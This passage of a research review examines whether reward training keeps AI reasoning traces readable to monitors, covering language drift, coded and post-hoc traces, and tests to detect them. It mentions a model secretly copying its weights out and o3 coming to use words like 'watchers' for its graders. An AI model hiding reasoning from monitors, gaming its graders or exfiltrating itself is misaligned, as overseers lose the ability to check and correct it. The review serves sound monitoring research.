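The percentages from small models are therefore a poor guide to frontier systems, but frontier systems probably follow the same pattern, in which outcome training tends to preserve or strengthen a model's reliance on its trace where the written steps raise accuracy, but doesn't necessarily do so elsewhere. Size alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on its trace. In the picture-rating study, the larger model still relied on its trace more than the smaller one did after training.

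## Whether a trace that does real work stays readable

The traces most worth reading could become the hardest to read, because outcome reward can most affect the wording of steps that influence the answer. That reward depends on whether the model's answer is right, not on whether a person can follow the reasoning. Text that doesn't influence the answer may stay in plain English because little pushes it away from that style.

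### The argument from necessity

Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect useful traces on hard tasks. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights out of a company's computers, probably require a lot of planning. Planning requires storing intermediate results, and in a transformer any long enough chain of steps has to pass through the trace. They add that people can understand the trace by default, because pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

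The proofs about serial computation support the first part of this argument but not the second. A transformer that writes "plum" for F computes just as well as one that writes F. Korbak and colleagues accept this and list other limits. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Fewer tasks will require a trace as models do more in their activations, and latent reasoning could remove the need for one. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning may look harmless while the revealing reasoning stays in the activations.

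### Why a needed word is hard to replace

Reward training somewhat protects a model's ordinary use of words, especially the words it needs. Suppose a model continues correctly 99% of the time after writing F, but only 10% of the time after writing "plum" instead. Writing "plum" lowers its success rate by 89 percentage points, so training makes "plum" rarer. The model could learn to read "plum" as F, but only from the traces that contain it, which are becoming rarer. To switch to a code, the model would have to learn to write and read it at the same time.

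A trace might drift a long way from English through a series of small changes, each of which the model can already use. If the model reasons equally well with "A→F" and "A leads to F", a reward for the answer alone favours neither, but a length penalty favours the arrow.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that reward sets no limit on how far this can go. They define a model's language drift as

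LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ],

where x is a question, P is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write, and π is the model's distribution. Drift can grow without limit while the expected reward never falls. Under imitation it can't pass some finite bound, because the training loss becomes very large if the model makes any of the example traces nearly impossible. The result concerns what could happen, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

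They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They suggest that developers of the most advanced models therefore can't make traces easier to monitor without losing performance. That doesn't follow, because their measure also counts a model as drifting when it makes fewer mistakes than people. Suppose 10% of the traces people write are flawed and end in a wrong answer. If a model writes the same kinds of traces but only 1% are flawed, its drift is 0.14. If only one in a million is flawed, its drift is 1.06, although its correct traces are just as readable.

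### How well others can follow current traces

The best evidence that traces stay readable when the model needs them comes from Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the traces of five reasoning models on difficult problems the models had solved. Each trace was scored from 0 to 4 for legibility, which is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, and for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer.

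Depending on the model, legibility averaged 97–99.9% of the maximum score and coverage 95–99%. The grader could detect flaws, since its legibility scores fell to 50% or less when the researchers garbled traces. But Emmons and colleagues inferred from the difficulty of the problems that the models needed their traces, and did not test this. A strong grader may also fill in missing steps by mistake. These models date from 2025, and monitors have since done worse on GPT-6 Astra, mostly because its traces are shorter.

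Weaker readers have more trouble following traces. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models. They gave two small models progressively longer openings of these traces and had them finish the problems. The more accurate of the 12 models tended to produce less helpful traces (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, but its traces ranked eleventh in usefulness. Emmons and colleagues' grader had given the same model 99.7% for legibility, so its traces are probably written clearly enough but leave out steps that a weak reader needs.

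The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, but their traces ranked first and third in usefulness. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all 12 models had solved, and the models may have needed a trace least on those problems.

### Words that drift

Sullivan and Koller looked for drift in three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each on grade-school mathematics, either by imitating worked solutions or with outcome reward. They then gave other small models part of a trace, without the question, and used them to predict the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reward training were harder to follow than those from imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

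Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would solve after training, while Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model learns something new from reward training. The evidence from three models is only suggestive, and after reward training Llama and Gemma still solved just 23% and 12% of the problems. So readers may have failed to guess an answer because the steps didn't lead to it, rather than because the words had changed meaning. In the paper's main example, the model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could be an ordinary mistake.

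Clearer evidence of changed meanings comes from a much larger model. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI compared versions of its o3 model from different points in reward training. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model instead of to something in the task. Noticing this took extensive manual review, and a grader could easily give full marks for legibility to a sentence that used the words this way.

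Sullivan and Koller describe a 2025 study by Jose in which reasoning models sometimes wrote passages that looked meaningless and performed considerably worse without them. This suggests that unreadable text can be load-bearing, although the models may have needed the token positions rather than the words.

Some apparent codes are human shorthand. *the unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines traces by DeepSeek V3.2, which drop verbs and spaces as they go on. The model's developers penalised length, but its abbreviations often save no tokens, which suggests that it isn't inventing a more compact language. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a passage of 92 tokens in shorthand took only 89 with the words written out. The model's occasional Chinese includes errors that people make when they type Chinese phonetically. The post concludes that the model is imitating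 people's hurried notes.

Commenters replied that this doesn't explain o3, which wrote things like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One of them, who had worked on the o3 research, said such repetition came mostly from later safety training, which included imitation, while the changes in meaning came from reward training. So outcome reward may not have caused the strangest text.

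Another commenter pointed out that many other models, some more capable than o3, write close to ordinary English. This is hard to interpret because developers seldom disclose whether they trained the traces to be readable. DeepSeek did try to correct R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese. According to Sullivan and Koller, a penalty for mixing languages made the traces easier to read but reduced performance.

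### Traces about the wrong maze

A trace can be readable yet unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and the correct path. For a second group of models, they swapped the records so that each example's record described a different maze.

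| Mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 10% | 80% | 83% |
| With loops | not reported | 56% | 89% |

The models trained on swapped traces solved at least as many new mazes of the same kind as models trained on unswapped traces, although none of the traces they produced was a valid search of the maze they were given. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of traces doesn't come from what they mean to a reader.

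That is too broad, because the answer in this task is itself a list of moves, so a model can do serial work while writing it, whatever the trace contains. The trace may also help as filler does, by providing extra positions. The researchers didn't delete or alter the finished models' traces, so the results don't show how far either group of models depended on them. A better test would be a task that needs many serial steps but has a one-word answer, because irrelevant text couldn't supply the missing steps.

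The researchers then gave the models outcome reward. On mazes with loops, the models that had learned from correct traces improved from 56% to 89%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. On mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 80% to 90% and validity stayed near 98%. Reward can therefore make a trace less accurate without making it any harder to read. (The check is strict, though. A single wrong operation in a trace of thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid.)

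### Reasoning in invented tokens

If human words aren't necessary, a model should be able to reason in tokens that start with no meaning. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 such tokens to existing models and allowed traces of up to 128 of them. The training had three parts:

1. The model saw a question, an ordinary written trace, a row of new tokens and the answer. The researchers blocked the answer from attending to the written trace, so anything useful in it had to pass through the new tokens.
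2. The model wrote its own row of new tokens from the question alone and learned to answer after it. The researchers went through these first two parts three times.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded rows that led to good responses, as judged by another model.

| Qwen3-8B on MATH problems | Accuracy | Tokens, including the response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Written traces, imitation then reward | 92.6% | 1,671 |
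| New tokens, reward only | 82.0% | 118 |
| New tokens, all three parts | 90.8% | 144 |

The new tokens were partly load-bearing. Shuffling them lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and keeping only the first 32 lowered it by 6. Neither change affected most answers, so the model didn't need the exact sequence for most of these problems.

On harder competition problems, the model scored 24.4%, against 25.6% for the version with written traces, and used about a third as many tokens. But it still used 3,438 tokens on average, and at most 128 could be new ones, so nearly all of its text was in the ordinary response, where it could still reason in words.

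Reward alone didn't produce a working language here. The new tokens became useful only after the model had learned to put information from human-readable traces into them. This fits the argument that a model has to learn to write a code and to read it at the same time. It also suggests that, unless a developer sets out to build such a code, outcome reward is more likely to gradually alter existing words than to replace them with a new language.

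### Telling a coded trace from a post-hoc one

Early answering, deletion and inserted mistakes all measure how the model's answer responds to a change in its trace, so they can't detect whether the trace is written in code. Suppose one model writes "H, A, F, M" and a copy consistently replaces each letter with an unrelated word. Deleting the last two steps harms both equally, and changing a step to J misleads the original exactly as much as changing it to the code word for J misleads the copy. Every probability is the same for both models, so every measure of dependence is too. A test that distinguishes them has to change the wording while keeping the ordinary meaning, or involve a reader who doesn't know the code.

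Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, tried the first approach on models with known defects. They fine-tuned four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of puzzle. The first learned from correct traces, and the second from the same traces written in a fixed code. The third learned to write about an unrelated puzzle before answering. The fourth had the answer in its prompt, which made its trace post-hoc.

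The researchers then compared p, the probability of the model's answer after its own trace, with p′, the probability after one of three changes. They removed the trace (necessity), replaced it with one about another task (substantivity), or had another model reword it (paraphrasability). For the first two, the score is

(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′).

For paraphrasing the sign is reversed, so a harmful rewording gives a negative score. The expected results were:

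| Trace | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | positive | about 0 | positive |
| Coded | positive | negative | positive |
| About another task | positive | about 0 | about 0 |
| Post-hoc | about 0 | unpredictable | unpredictable |

The necessity measure separates the post-hoc trace from the rest but gives the same result for a clear trace and a coded one, which only paraphrasing distinguishes. As training went on, each defect mostly showed up in the measure expected to detect it.

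The paraphrasing test has the weakest evidence. In a check with different paraphrasers, the coded model's average score was only −0.02 to −0.05, and scores varied between examples by about as much or more. On one puzzle, the signal faded later in training. Rewording can also harm a model that uses no code, as von Recum and colleagues found when paraphrased traces lost their expressions of doubt. The test could also miss a gradual change of meaning, because a model that uses "watchers" to mean its graders might understand "observers" the same way.

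The necessity test used an easy case because the post-hoc model could copy the answer from its prompt, while in practice a model would have to work the answer out in its activations. The formula also exaggerates small changes when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 99.99% to 99.9% scores 0.82, close to the 0.91 for a fall from 90% to 10%. Liu and colleagues have no independent way to check that a trace is healthy, so they compare each model with its version from before this training.

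The SR score in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* avoids some of these problems by using an outside reader. If an answer depends heavily on the trace but SR is low, the trace may be in a code the reader can't follow, or it may merely refer back to the question. On the hardest MATH problems, outcome training raised both dependence and SR, which is evidence against such a code on those problems.
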